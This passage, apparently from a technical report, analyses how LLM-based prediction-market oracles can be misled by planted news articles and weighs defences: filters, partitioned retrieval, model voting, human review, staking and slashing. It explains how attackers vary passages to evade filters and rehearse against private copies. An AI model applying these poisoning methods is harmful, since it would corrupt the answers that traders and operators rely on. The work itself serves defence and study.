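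A judge that reads one passage at a time will probably miss this attack. Splitting the evidence may work unusually well against it, because the pieces of the claim would end up in different parts and never reach the model together. Pereira and colleagues didn't test this, and the attacker could go back to documents that each make the full claim.

Varying the planted documents also defeats filters that look for similar documents. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted five passages per question that differed in style, one of which cast doubt on the evidence for the true answer. They compared these with five passages from PoisonedRAG, an established attack, on 100 HotpotQA questions. The system read five passages, so the attacker could supply everything it read. The table shows results averaged over three open models, for an attacker with no access to the search system's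 internals.

| Defence | What it relies on | PoisonedRAG | Varied passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Similarity between passages, and the model's own knowledge | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | Similarity and contradictions between passages | 2% | 26% |
| RAGuard | Predictable text, and an unusually close match to the question | 6% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | A majority of honest passages | 68% | 70% |
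| ReliabilityRAG | A consistent set of honest passages | 93% | 92% |

Variety made a large difference to the first three defences and almost none to the last two, which had already failed because the planted passages were in the majority. Newer methods also assume that most of the retrieved texts are genuine. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which also comes with a mathematical guarantee, allows planted texts to make up 20% of the results in its standard test, rounded down, which is one text out of eight.

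### Why an oracle that searches the web cannot split its index

Splitting an archive requires assigning each document to a part before any search. An operator can do this with a private collection, but a commercial search service returns a ranked list of pages from its own index, and the operator normally can't restrict it to a random eighth of the web. If eight agents each search the whole web, the same planted article can reach all of them. This is why the multi-agent systems that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt retrieved the article so often, and why the researchers conclude that the systems most exposed to the attack can't use the strongest defence tested.

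The operator can still split the results after the search, as Lu and Zhang did, but the planted articles may already make up most of them. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), designed for web search, tries to deal with this using search rankings. The model answers from each page separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages. The model gives its final answer from that set alone.

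Shen and colleagues prove that this is very likely to exclude every planted page when there are many pages, at most a fifth of them are planted, and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. With a perfect checker, the limit on the planted share rises to just under half. When one of ten pages contained hidden instructions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on news questions with this defence was 70% or 76%, depending on that page's position, compared with 76% without an attack. An undefended system's accuracy fell from 77% to 49% when the attack page ranked first.

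The method also relies on high rankings being hard to obtain. That is reasonable for a search like "best-selling sedan", where established sites have competed for years, but much less certain for an obscure contract, which may have few genuine pages to outrank. In Lu and Zhang's archive, the best-placed planted article ranked 3.4 on average. Planted articles also tend to agree with one another, so once they are in the majority, they form the largest consistent set.

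An operator could instead give each agent its own list of websites, so that no page could reach two agents. Zhang and Stadie mention isolating sources this way but did not test it. The attacker would then need a site on most of the lists, which would be difficult if the lists contain established publishers but hardly an obstacle if they admit new domains. The operator could also collect pages into a private archive and split that among the agents, but would have to run a crawler and might miss the latest reports. Either way, all reprints of a news agency story should go to the same agent, or a single corrupted report could still win the vote.

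### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Few experiments have let attackers design their articles around a particular defence. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a partial exception, tested hybrid search, which matches text by both meaning and keyword. Attacks optimised only against matching by meaning never succeeded, but attacks optimised against both kinds of matching succeeded 20% to 44% of the time. The samples were small, with 25 questions in the main confirmation.

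Hybrid search was the weakest option against Zhang and Stadie's readable articles. It retrieved the planted article in 15% of runs on stock questions, compared with 2% to 4% for four other single-search systems, apparently because keyword matching favours an article about exactly the right company and event. An operator who chose hybrid search to block another kind of attack would have made this one more likely to work.

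The attacker could not rehearse in either of the two strongest tests of filters. Zhang and Stadie did not adjust their altered articles to get past the judge, and Chen and colleagues wrote their passages without any feedback from the defences. An attacker who can rehearse on a private copy would therefore probably achieve a higher flip rate than the 18% measured against the combined defence.

Whether the majority rule holds depends only on how many parts the planted articles reach and how far the honest parts agree, not on how well the attacker writes. An operator who relies on it needs an independent reason to expect planted articles to stay in the minority, such as verified publishers or plenty of genuine coverage, and should check that this reason applies before each contract settles.

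## Combining several models and passing hard cases to people

Partitioned retrieval gives one model several separate sets of evidence. An operator can instead give several models the same evidence and take a vote. This helps when one model misreads good evidence and the others don't, but not when every model follows the same bad evidence.

Both failures occur without an attacker. One of Kota's test questions asked whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, and one model thought the question was about a performer named Star. A vote can correct such a mistake if the other models answer correctly, but here they overlooked the word and were also wrong. On another question, all three models wrongly concluded that the actor Glen Powell had not hosted *Saturday Night Live* that season, because none of the ten articles they received mentioned it. An attacker who plants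 an article causes this second kind of failure deliberately.

### What voting adds

Kota gave GPT-5 Nano (called GPT-4o in the results tables), DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B identical search results for 1,189 resolved questions from KalshiBench, a public set of Kalshi contracts. Each model answered yes or no and rated its confidence from 0 to 1. The best single model, DeepSeek, got 82.42% right. A majority vote got 82.93%, and a vote weighted by confidence got 83.43%. The weighted vote got 12 more questions right than DeepSeek alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

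Voting should have helped much more if the models' mistakes had been unrelated. The majority answer of three such models, each right 82% of the time, would be correct in 0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 of cases, or about 91%. But Kota's models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. For Kota's three pairs of models, it ranged from 0.529 to 0.689.

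Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. DeepSeek was wrong on 17.6% of Kota's questions and Llama on 18.8%, with a correlation of 0.689. If their errors had been unrelated, both models would have been wrong on 3.3% of the questions. The correlation adds 10.2 points, so they were both wrong on about 13.5%. Llama was therefore also wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong.

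Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

votes. Kohli's nine models came from seven developers and judged whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. Together they scored 72.0%, while the best of them scored 71.8% alone. Kota's three models had an average correlation of 0.60 and were worth about 1.4 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never take the total above 1 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.7.

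A large panel of models can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared unusually diverse panels of models with other panels of equal capability. The diverse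 panels' results ranged from 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 questions to 2.6 more, depending on the benchmark.

Chen (2026) also points out, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, that any method that picks one of the models' answers can't be right when every model is wrong. Kota's three models were unanimously wrong on about 114 questions, or 9.6%, so even a perfect way of choosing among them would have reached only 90.4% accuracy. Correlations between pairs of models can underestimate how often all the models fail together. On one set of maths problems, all 67 of Chen's models failed together about 2.5 times as often as the pairwise correlations predicted. An auditor should therefore count unanimous errors directly, with and without planted articles.

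Averaging many copies of the same model has a similar weakness. When Zhang and Stadie showed a fabricated article to every agent in the AIA Forecaster, it changed 39% of individual agents' decisions and 34% of the final ones. Averaging ten agents and adding a supervisor therefore reduced the rate by only five percentage points.

### Why debate did not help

Kota also had the models debate. Each model answered separately, then saw the other two models' anonymised answers and reasoning and could change its own. Accuracy was 76.11%, lower than any of the models achieved alone. Kota explains that a confidently wrong model can argue another out of a right answer. Earlier work found that debate helped in arithmetic, where a model can check each step of an argument. But when the evidence about an event is ambiguous, a well-argued wrong interpretation may look as good as the right one. Debate did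 the most harm to the accuracy of the OpenAI model, whose errors were least like the others'. It abandoned 26 right answers and only 16 wrong ones.

These changes explain very little of the fall, however. Only 88 answers changed during the debates, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The debate system made 81 more errors than the majority vote, but the difference existed before the models debated. On questions where its models agreed in the first round, it gave about 198 wrong answers, compared with 114 on the unanimous questions in the version without debate. The first round should have matched the independent vote, but it apparently used different prompts, which may be the cause. The experiment shows that errors can spread in a debate, but it doesn't show that debating lowers accuracy by seven points.

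Debate also adds no new evidence. If two models repeat a claim from a planted article, the third may treat their arguments as further support for it. Kota raises this possibility but does not test it.

### When a review is worth its cost

Disagreement between models is more useful as a warning. Kota proposes that the oracle settle a question by itself only if all three models agree and their average confidence is above the median of 0.91. Answers that met both conditions were 97.87% accurate and covered 47% of the questions. People would review the rest. If they answered all of those correctly, overall accuracy would be about 99%. At $50 per review, the cost would average $26 per answer.

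The rule takes no account of the money at stake. Let e be the chance that the oracle's answer is wrong. A review catches a wrong answer with probability d, so it avoids an average loss of edL. It is worth its cost, v, if

edL > v

or, equivalently, if e is greater than v ÷ (dL). This leaves out the harm from reviewers who overturn right answers. The table applies the formula to Kota's results, with v at $50 and d at 0.9 as before.

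| Models' answers | Share of questions | Accuracy | Review pays if a false answer costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 47% | 97.87% | $2,600 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 35% | 75.42% | $230 |
| Split two to one | 18% | 57.82% | $130 |

If a false answer on a contract would cost $100,000, a $50 review saves about $1,900 on average, even in the safest group. For a $100 contract, no group is worth reviewing. The percentages are also less certain than they would be with 1,189 independent questions, because the questions come from only 703 markets.

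### How an attack breaks the estimate

Kota planted no false evidence, so these error rates describe only ordinary mistakes. When all three models agree with high confidence, e is 2.1%. On a contract where a false answer would cost $2,000, a review would then save about $38 on average and cost $50, so the operator accepts the answer.

Now suppose someone has planted an article that leads all three models to the same confident, false answer half the time. A confident, unanimous answer on this contract then has at least a 50% chance of being false, and reviewing it would save at least $900. But the operator can't tell from the votes and confidence scores that the contract is under attack, because they look the same as they did without one. Reviewing all confident, unanimous answers is worthwhile if more than about one in 74 of them comes from a contract under attack, and Kota's data can't show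 whether that many do.

"Half the time" is plausible for a forecaster. Each of four models in Zhang and Stadie's test reversed 73% to 77% of its opposing prediction-market forecasts after reading a planted article. If those rates applied to the same questions, three models would reverse together about 40% of the time if their responses were independent, and up to 73% of the time if they were closely related. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for resolvers.

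Confidence scores also become unreliable under attack. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that answer without reasoning first. Without an attack, the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was under four percentage points. With planted text, it was more than 38 points in six of eight tests. In one case, accuracy was 37% while average confidence was 76%. Strong wording is also a poor sign that an answer is correct. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), poisoning lowered a system's accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but reduced the share of strongly worded answers by only 4.3 points.

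Kota suggests that an article that fooled two of three models would split the vote and trigger a review. That would catch some attacks, but an attacker who can rehearse on a private copy of the system would keep rewriting the article until all three models agreed. Attackers can also use a fixed escalation rule to work out which answers nobody will check, so the operator still needs to check some answers at random to deter them.

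Attackers may also want to trigger reviews. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes earlier attacks in which poisoned training data made a classifier pass many more cases to people. Someone attacking an oracle could plant contradictory articles about dozens of small contracts, hoping to split the models' votes and keep the reviewers busy while a large contract settles. At $10 an article and $50 a review, this would cost the operator more than the attacker.

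### Triggers that are harder to control

The operator needs reasons to escalate that don't depend on how persuasive the planted text is.

| Reason to escalate | How an attacker could avoid it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer would be costly | Attack smaller contracts for less money | Follows from the formula, but no experiment |
| The answer depends on one new article or an unfamiliar publisher | Use several established outlets | Proposed by Zhang and Stadie, but untested |
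| The answer contradicts the market price | Move the price as well | In use by UMA's bot, but no published test under attack |
| The answer contradicts an authenticated record | Corrupt the record | Tests of a similar method in network security |

The first is the easiest to apply, provided that the operator adds up the stakes on related contracts.

An operator could rerun the oracle without each publisher in turn and pass the question to a person if removing one changes the answer. Relying on the model to flag the problem would catch fewer attacks, since the AIA Forecaster's supervisor usually flagged no concerns about sourcing. Zhang and Stadie suggest giving less weight to any event with a single source. Nobody has measured how much genuine breaking news this would discount.

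Lu and Zhang propose comparing forecasts with market prices as part of a wider "audit layer", which they did not test. Their examples suggest that it could work. In the Tether example, the attacked forecast was 95% when the market price was 9%. Similar attacks produced forecasts of 85% that China would lift its ban on Bitcoin and that Nice would win the French football league, when both market prices were 1%. The 85% price check in UMA's bot would have rejected a "yes" on all three, although these are only three chosen examples.

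### Testing answers against an independent record

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) tests a version of the last trigger. Four detection programs label network traffic as harmless or as a type of attack, and a language model combines their reports. Zhang made one, two or three of the programs report the same false label. As an independent check, Zhang compared the raw traffic, which the programs could not alter, with known examples. The table shows the accuracy of five ways to reach a verdict.

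| Method | One program corrupted | Two corrupted | Three corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 50–72% | 16–34% | 0–8% |
| Majority vote | 71–72% | 28–31% | 0% |
| Weighted vote, with the check as a fifth voter | 100% | 86–87% | 53–54% |
| Check tests the leading answers, fixed rule decides | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
| Check tests the leading answers, language model decides | 100% | 89–92% | 84–88% |

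Zhang calls the method in the last two rows conflict-aware evidence verification. It ignores the confidence that each program reports, because an attacker who corrupts a program also controls that number. It takes a simple vote and then tests the leading answers against the independent check. If the check supports neither of the top two, the fixed rule gives no verdict. That rule never returned the false label, so all its failures were cases that an oracle could have passed to a person.

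The check was right every time when used alone, which makes the method look better than it would with a less accurate check. Zhang then mislabelled 5% to 30% of the check's reference examples. When at most one program was corrupted, the faulty check often overruled programs that were right, and it worked better as a fifth voter. When two or more were corrupted, testing answers against the check still worked better. This suggests that an oracle should let a reliable authenticated record block an answer, however many articles support it. A less reliable record should count as one source among several unless the operator expects most of the others to be false.

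Making the comparison with a fixed rule, where possible, is also safer. In an earlier version of the method, language models followed the false label in 307 of the cases passed to them, although the check pointed to the right answer every time. In 88% of those cases, the model's explanation cited the check to support the false label. Zhang used laboratory traffic from 2017, small open models and corruption that did not adapt to the defence, so the percentages won't apply to prediction markets.

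### Who decides the escalated cases

Having a stronger model review hard cases would cost less than having a person do it. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket markets that traders had disputed and UMA had since resolved. Each model searched the web and answered three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's outcome on 89.58% of the markets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.03% and GPT-4o on 78.38%.

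These figures measure agreement with UMA, which isn't always right. By this standard, "yes" would have counted as the correct answer on the Ukrainian mineral deal. The researchers also relied on a prompt to stop the models from using information published after UMA's decision, so some models may have found the outcome online. Some of the markets were probably easy too, because the sequence that Wen and colleagues give as typical (a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution) involves no vote by UMA's token holders.

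Asking one model several times didn't show whether it was right. A search-enabled version of GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on 86% of the markets but had the lowest agreement with UMA, at 71%. None of these tests included planted evidence. A model used as a reviewer would need separate evidence, as any other verifier would.

An operator who sends only contracts with unclear wording straight to a person will probably miss most disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones and asked which would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and identified only 34% of the disputed markets. The researchers conclude that most disputes arise from later events and conflicting reports, which can't be predicted from the wording.

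The material human reviewers receive can also mislead them. Kota cites research in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was right. A reviewer should therefore read the contract's rules and the authenticated record before seeing the models' answers.

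## Using stakes, bonds and review to make false settlement unprofitable

A reviewer who has read the right evidence may still give a false answer if it pays to do so. Oracles that let strangers propose and judge answers therefore require deposits. Proposers and disputers post bonds, as on Polymarket. Voters deposit a stake and can lose some or all of it for a false vote, which is called slashing. Deposits can deter people from lying, but they do much less against planted articles, because their authors don't have to deposit anything.

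### From a bond to a vote

Bonds give people a reason to dispute a false answer only if they expect to win. When a Polymarket dispute goes to a vote, the winner gets their own $750 bond back plus half of the loser's. A disputer therefore gains $375 or loses $750, and needs a better than two-thirds chance of winning to expect a profit, even if checking the answer costs nothing. Someone who knows that an answer is false may stay silent if a planted article looks likely to convince the voters. An attacker can also force a vote on a correct answer by disputing it twice. The two disputes risk about $1,500, which is little compared with a payout of $100,000.

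Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, voters submit their votes in coded form and reveal them only after submissions close, so they can't copy one another. An answer wins if holders of at least 65% of all staked tokens choose it and at least five million tokens are voted. Otherwise the question moves to another round, and after four such delays it can be deleted. Holders of just over 35% of staked tokens can therefore block any answer, so an attacker who only wants a delay needs far fewer tokens than one who wants a false payout.

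### Weaknesses of a final token vote

UMA treats the answer that wins the vote as the correct one. Anyone who votes for a different answer, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1% of their stake to those who voted for the winning answer. If a dishonest group wins, honest voters pay the penalty. Even when dishonest voters lose, the penalty is small. A voter with $500,000 staked would lose $500, and a modest bet on the market could be worth more than that.

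UMA's *FAQs* acknowledge that these penalties are small. The protocol relies mainly on the token's price, which its developers expect to collapse if voters corrupt a result. Voters can't withdraw their stakes for a week, so they would bear the loss. But that loss doesn't depend on how much a particular market pays, so it may not deter an attack on a very large one. The *FAQs* also claim that an attacker would have to acquire 65% of all UMA tokens, but the threshold applies only to staked tokens, and an attacker could bribe or mislead their owners instead of buying the tokens.

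An attacker would have to win over only a few token owners to control UMA's votes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, reports that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide any question. It adds that if a successful attack lowers the token's price, the next attack costs less.

*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome. Barron's (2026) sampled 50 markets that UMA had settled by vote and found voters with active bets in 36 of them, all of whom sided with their own bets. This doesn't prove dishonesty, since people who are sure of an answer would both bet on it and vote for it. The two analyses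 give very different frequencies, so it isn't clear how often voters have money on the outcome.

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that voters' conflicts of interest weren't large enough to matter. Polymarket replied that slashing deters false votes regardless of the bets a voter holds, but a 0.1% penalty seems unlikely to do that. UMA has an emergency procedure for bypassing the vote, but its developers designed it for failures of the voting system, not as a routine appeal against a false result.

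### How much stake a market needs

Liu and colleagues propose a protocol, tested only in simulation, that ties the penalty to the possible gain and adds a trusted reviewer above the voters. As on UMA, only a disputed answer goes to a vote. Voters commit stake to that market, and the vote goes ahead only if they commit enough. The market pays out on the winning answer at once, but the stake behind that answer stays locked, for 48 hours in the simulation. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to the reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the vote was false, the voters who supported it lose their committed stake, which is used to compensate the harmed traders. The reviewer does not reverse the payout.

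Let π be the most that anyone could gain from a false settlement and α the share of the committed stake needed to decide the vote. The market then needs a total stake of at least

r = π ÷ α

If π is $100,000 and α is 0.5, r is $200,000. An attacker must then risk at least $100,000 to force a false result, which is as much as they could gain. If voters had committed only $150,000 in total, an attacker could win with $75,000 and profit by $25,000. A higher threshold reduces the total stake required, to about $154,000 at UMA's 65%, but makes it easier to block an answer.

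The protocol lets voters pledge the same stake to several markets, which is called restaking. Suppose one person pledges the same $200,000 to three markets like the one above and is the only voter in each. Each market seems to have enough stake, but without a further rule, the voter could falsify all three, gain $300,000 and lose only $200,000.

To prevent this, the protocol divides each market's requirement among its voters:

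voter's load = r × (voter's commitment ÷ total commitment)

A voter's loads across all markets can't add up to more than the voter's stake. The lone voter would have a load of $200,000 in each market, or $600,000 in all, so the protocol would admit only one of the three. The amounts a voter pledges can add up to more than the stake. A voter with $100,000 could pledge all of it to each of two markets if each had $400,000 committed in total, because the load in each would be $50,000.

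### Why no group of voters can profit

The proof divides the attackers' gain among them and shows that no attacker's share is larger than their loss. Suppose voters commit a total of W = $250,000 to the market in the example.

1. The attackers need at least αW, or $125,000, to decide the vote. Assign each attacker r ÷ W of the gain, here 80 cents, for every dollar they use in the attack. These shares add up to at least αr, which equals π, so they cover the whole $100,000.
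2. The vote goes ahead only if W is at least r, so r ÷ W is never more than 1. An attacker's share in any market is therefore no larger than the stake they used there.
3. Attackers can't use more stake in a market than they committed to it. Each attacker's shares across all markets therefore add up to no more than their total load, which the protocol caps at their stake.
4. The reviewer confiscates the stake used in every successful attack, up to the attacker's whole stake. By steps 2 and 3, this is at least as much as the attacker's total share. Adding up all the attackers, the group loses at least as much as it gains.

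The theorem covers groups of voters who attack several markets together. It also covers a trader who bribes voters, since the bribe comes out of the same gain. But π has to be a true upper limit on that gain. Liu and colleagues base it on a market's financial exposure, such as its open interest, which leaves out side bets and political motives.

They also assume that somebody appeals against every false result and that the reviewer always catches it. If the reviewer catches only a share d of false results, the requirement for a single market becomes π ÷ (αd) by the same reasoning. That is about $222,000 if d is 0.9 and $400,000 if d is 0.5.

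### Paying voters to check

Having enough stake behind a vote doesn't help if nobody checks the evidence. At $12 an hour, 20 minutes of checking costs $4, but a UMA voter with $1,000 staked who votes correctly instead of missing the vote saves only $1 and receives a small share of other voters' penalties. UMA's basic staking rewards don't depend on how well people vote. Guessing is also fairly safe. A voter who always answered "too early" would have matched the outcome of 53.9% of the 3,323 UMA votes that Liu and colleagues examined.

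The proposed protocol therefore pays voters for each market. It could pay a fixed rate per dollar of stake or divide a fixed pool in proportion to stake. Liu and colleagues prefer the pool because it limits spending. In one of their examples, the fixed rate costs five times as much as the pool, because the lowest rate that attracts any voter attracts one with 100 times the stake needed.

For a single market, they find a suitable pool by listing voters in order of checking cost per dollar of stake, lowest first. They add each voter whose share of the pool would cover the cost of checking, then look for the smallest pool that attracts enough stake. Suppose a market needs $200,000 of stake, and three voters have $150,000, $100,000 and $20,000, with checking costs of $4 each. With a pool of $10, the first two take part and receive $6 and $4. The third would receive only 74 cents, so stays out.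 With a smaller pool, the second voter would also stay out, leaving too little stake.

Handling several markets together is harder because the same voters may be needed in all of them. Liu and colleagues select the largest voters until their stakes cover the combined requirement. They then make each market's pool large enough that these voters will commit their full stakes, even if every other voter joins and takes a share. This method can cost more than necessary, but finding the cheapest workable pool is computationally hard even for one market.

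### What the simulation found

Liu and colleagues applied these methods to 3,029 Polymarket markets that were challenged before June 2026 and went to a UMA vote. They set π to each market's open interest when the challenge was made and α to 65%, and used the stakes that UMA voters held at the time. In 24 markets, the requirement exceeded the total available stake. The protocol would have admitted the other 3,005, or 99.2%.

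They had no data on the cost of checking, so they simulated three cost levels, with 1,000 runs per market at each. The table shows the reward pools needed. The last two columns come from a separate test of 401 groups of markets, most of which contained more than one market.

| Average cost of one check | Enough for 99% of admitted markets | Enough for 95% of groups | Enough for 99% of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
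| $0.20 (AI-assisted search) | about $20 | $22 | $200 |
| $1 (about 5 minutes' work) | about $120 | $109 | $1,002 |
| $4 (about 20 minutes' work) | about $480 | $435 | $4,009 |

Most of these amounts are small because the pool pays only for voters' time, and honest voters get their stakes back. Liu and colleagues point out that one forfeited $750 bond would cover the reward for 99% of markets even at the highest cost. But UMA already gives half of that bond to the winner of the dispute, and the remaining $375 would cover the $120 reward but not the $480 one.

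The 99.2% admission rate probably overstates the share of money the protocol would protect. The excluded markets held more money than the voters' stake could secure, so they may account for a larger share of the money than of the markets. The researchers also tested each market as if no other market relied on the same stake. The dollar value of UMA's stake has fallen since 2025, and on some dates it would have been too small to secure a $5 million market, which needs about $7.7 million in stake.

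### Stakes do not bind an outsider

Suppose the three voters in the earlier example are deciding the rain contract. A planted article convinces the two who check, and they vote "no". The attacker receives $100,000 after spending $4,000. A reviewer later finds the mistake and confiscates $250,000 from the two honest voters, but nothing from the attacker. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because Liu and colleagues assume that every voter who pays to check learns the correct answer.

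The low rewards make deception easier because the method often recruits only one or a few large voters. In this example, the first voter holds 60% of the committed stake, so an attacker needs to mislead only that voter. If the article convinces everyone who might have objected to the proposed answer, no vote takes place.

A penalty large enough to stop liars may also drive away honest voters, because voters who can be deceived would demand much higher pay. The first voter makes a profit of $2 while risking $150,000, so they would expect to lose money if their chance of an honest error were above about one in 75,000. If the chance were 1%, voters with $200,000 at risk would expect to lose $2,000, and the pool would have to be at least that large instead of $10. UMA's 0.1% penalty would reduce this expected loss to $2, but it would hardly deter somebody with a $100,000 bet.

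An operator could reduce the penalty for voters who show what evidence they relied on, but a dishonest voter could plant an article and cite it as their evidence. Slashing only voters who had bet on the false answer would protect honest voters better, but people can bet through accounts that nobody can trace to them.

Slashing is also hard to justify when a question has no definite answer. Wen and colleagues describe a market with more than $200 million in trading volume on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and traders disagreed about whether that counted. The Defiant (2026) covers a dispute over a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy. The sale took place before the market's deadline but became public only afterwards. Liu and colleagues leave such ambiguous markets out of their model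 because a reviewer can't fairly punish voters for choosing one of two reasonable readings.

### Whether the final reviewer reads the same sources

Secret ballots stop voters from copying one another's votes, but voters can still read the same planted article. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* directs them to the source named in the question and to Discord channels where people discuss disputes. An attacker might be able to post in those channels. Because UMA rewards agreement with the majority, a voter who recognises the article as false may still vote in line with it if most others seem likely to believe it. Researchers have designed voting schemes that provably reward honest reports, but *SoK* notes that these can also fail when voters rely on a common source.

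AI assistance could make this worse. It cuts the simulated cost of a check from $4 to 20 cents, and UMA already encourages people to automate their voting. But if most voters use similar models and searches, one article could mislead holders of more than 65% of the stake. Even with hundreds of voters, the vote would then have the same weakness as a panel of models whose errors are correlated.

A final review, like any other check, has a d close to zero if it relies on the same articles as the voters, and the required stake, π ÷ (αd), would then be unrealistically large. The review could even help the attacker, who could appeal against a true answer, convince the reviewer with planted articles and have the honest voters slashed. The reviewer should therefore start from an authenticated record or contact the organisation concerned directly. A list of the reviewer's sources would let an auditor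 check how many of them the voters had also read.

Under Liu and colleagues' protocol, an outside attacker keeps the money even if the reviewer later finds the deception. Requiring every answer to pass review before the payout would cut the attacker's expected profit in the earlier rain example from $46,000 to $1,000. Holding $100,000 for two more days would cost traders about $27 in interest at 5% a year, plus the cost of the review. For an oracle exposed to planted articles, that delay seems well worth it on contracts of this size.

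### What a proof about the model can show

Some oracles pay independent computer operators to run the model. These operators might save money by using a smaller model or inventing an answer. Verifiable inference lets others check that they ran the right model. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which a verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the same model. Because the verifier already has the whole text, it can process it in one pass instead of generating the answer piece by piece. The verifier then compares samples of the model's internal values with those the operator reported, allowing for small differences between machines.

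Wang and colleagues estimate that this check costs about 1% as much as running the model. By their formula, the percentage equals the prompt's share of the total text, so it is that low only when the prompt is much shorter than the answer. For an oracle that reads 1,100 words of news and writes 100, it would be 92%. At the prices Zhang and Stadie paid for single-search forecasts, the check would still cost less than a cent.

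As with Delphi's re-runnable models, a successful check shows only that the model ran correctly on its prompt, which may still contain a planted article. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes an existing method that detects changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. It could expose an operator who added an article to the prompt after the evidence had been fixed, but it would not detect a planted article that the search had already retrieved.

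These proofs could still make slashing fairer. The oracle could confiscate the stake of an operator who ran the wrong model without punishing one who ran the right model on false evidence. It could also require a separate bond from whoever gathers the evidence, to deter them from altering or omitting documents. But the search results may have deceived that person too, and slashing them would then raise the same problem as slashing a deceived voter.

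## Choosing the cheapest adequate combination of defences

An operator wants attacks to lose money on average and wants to spend as little as possible on making that happen. For each answer, the operator therefore tries to minimise

model fees + verification + delay + lost trading + harm to clean answers

while keeping the attacker's expected profit, s(1 − qd)G − c − qdF, at or below zero. Harm to clean answers is the cost of right answers that a defence withholds or makes wrong when nobody is attacking. No published study solves this problem for an LLM oracle. The calculations below combine measured results with the formulas from earlier sections, and most of the prices are assumptions.

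| Defence | Effect on the attacker's profit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on payouts | Lowers G | Leaves gains outside the market untouched |
| Authenticated sources | Raise c, because the attacker has to corrupt a source | A genuine page can still be wrong |
| Partitioned retrieval | Lowers s for a given number of articles | Needs plenty of genuine coverage |
| Passage filter | Lowers s | Discards genuine news |
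| Verification | Raises q, and raises d if it uses separate evidence | Takes time and staff |
| Bonds and penalties | Raise F | Don't reach people who only publish articles |

The running example assumes a $20,000 penalty, which would have to come from a deposit on each trading account, frozen winnings from other contracts, or a court. A proposer's bond can't supply it because the attacker doesn't propose the answer. An attacker who trades from an anonymous wallet may face no penalty.

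### The largest payout that is safe

Setting the attacker's profit to zero and solving for G gives the payout below which an attack loses money:

largest safe payout = (cost of articles + qdF) ÷ (s(1 − qd) − token price)

If the denominator is zero or negative, the attack is never profitable, however large the market. The table uses assumed values of $0.03 for tokens, $1,000 for one article and 90% for the share of attacks that verification catches.

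| s | Nobody verifies | Half verified, no penalty | Half verified, $20,000 penalty | All verified, no penalty | All verified, $20,000 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,100 | $4,100 | $41,000 | $50,000 | $950,000 |
| 0.1 | $14,300 | $40,000 | $400,000 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.03 or less | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Defences reinforce one another. Lowering s from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the limit about sevenfold, verifying half the answers with a penalty raises it about 19-fold, and doing both raises it almost 190-fold.

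Better checks can also replace the penalty. With s at 0.5 and every answer verified, raising the share of attacks the check catches from 90% to 94% would remove the limit. An operator that can't identify its traders should therefore spend money on better evidence for the verifier before trying to enforce fines.

The bottom row is hard to reach because s can't be lower than the oracle's ordinary error rate. In Kota's experiment, only the unanimous, high-confidence answers had an error rate below 3%. Contracts whose losing tokens have fallen to three cents are probably easier than Kota's average question, but the operator should check this.

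### What a cap costs

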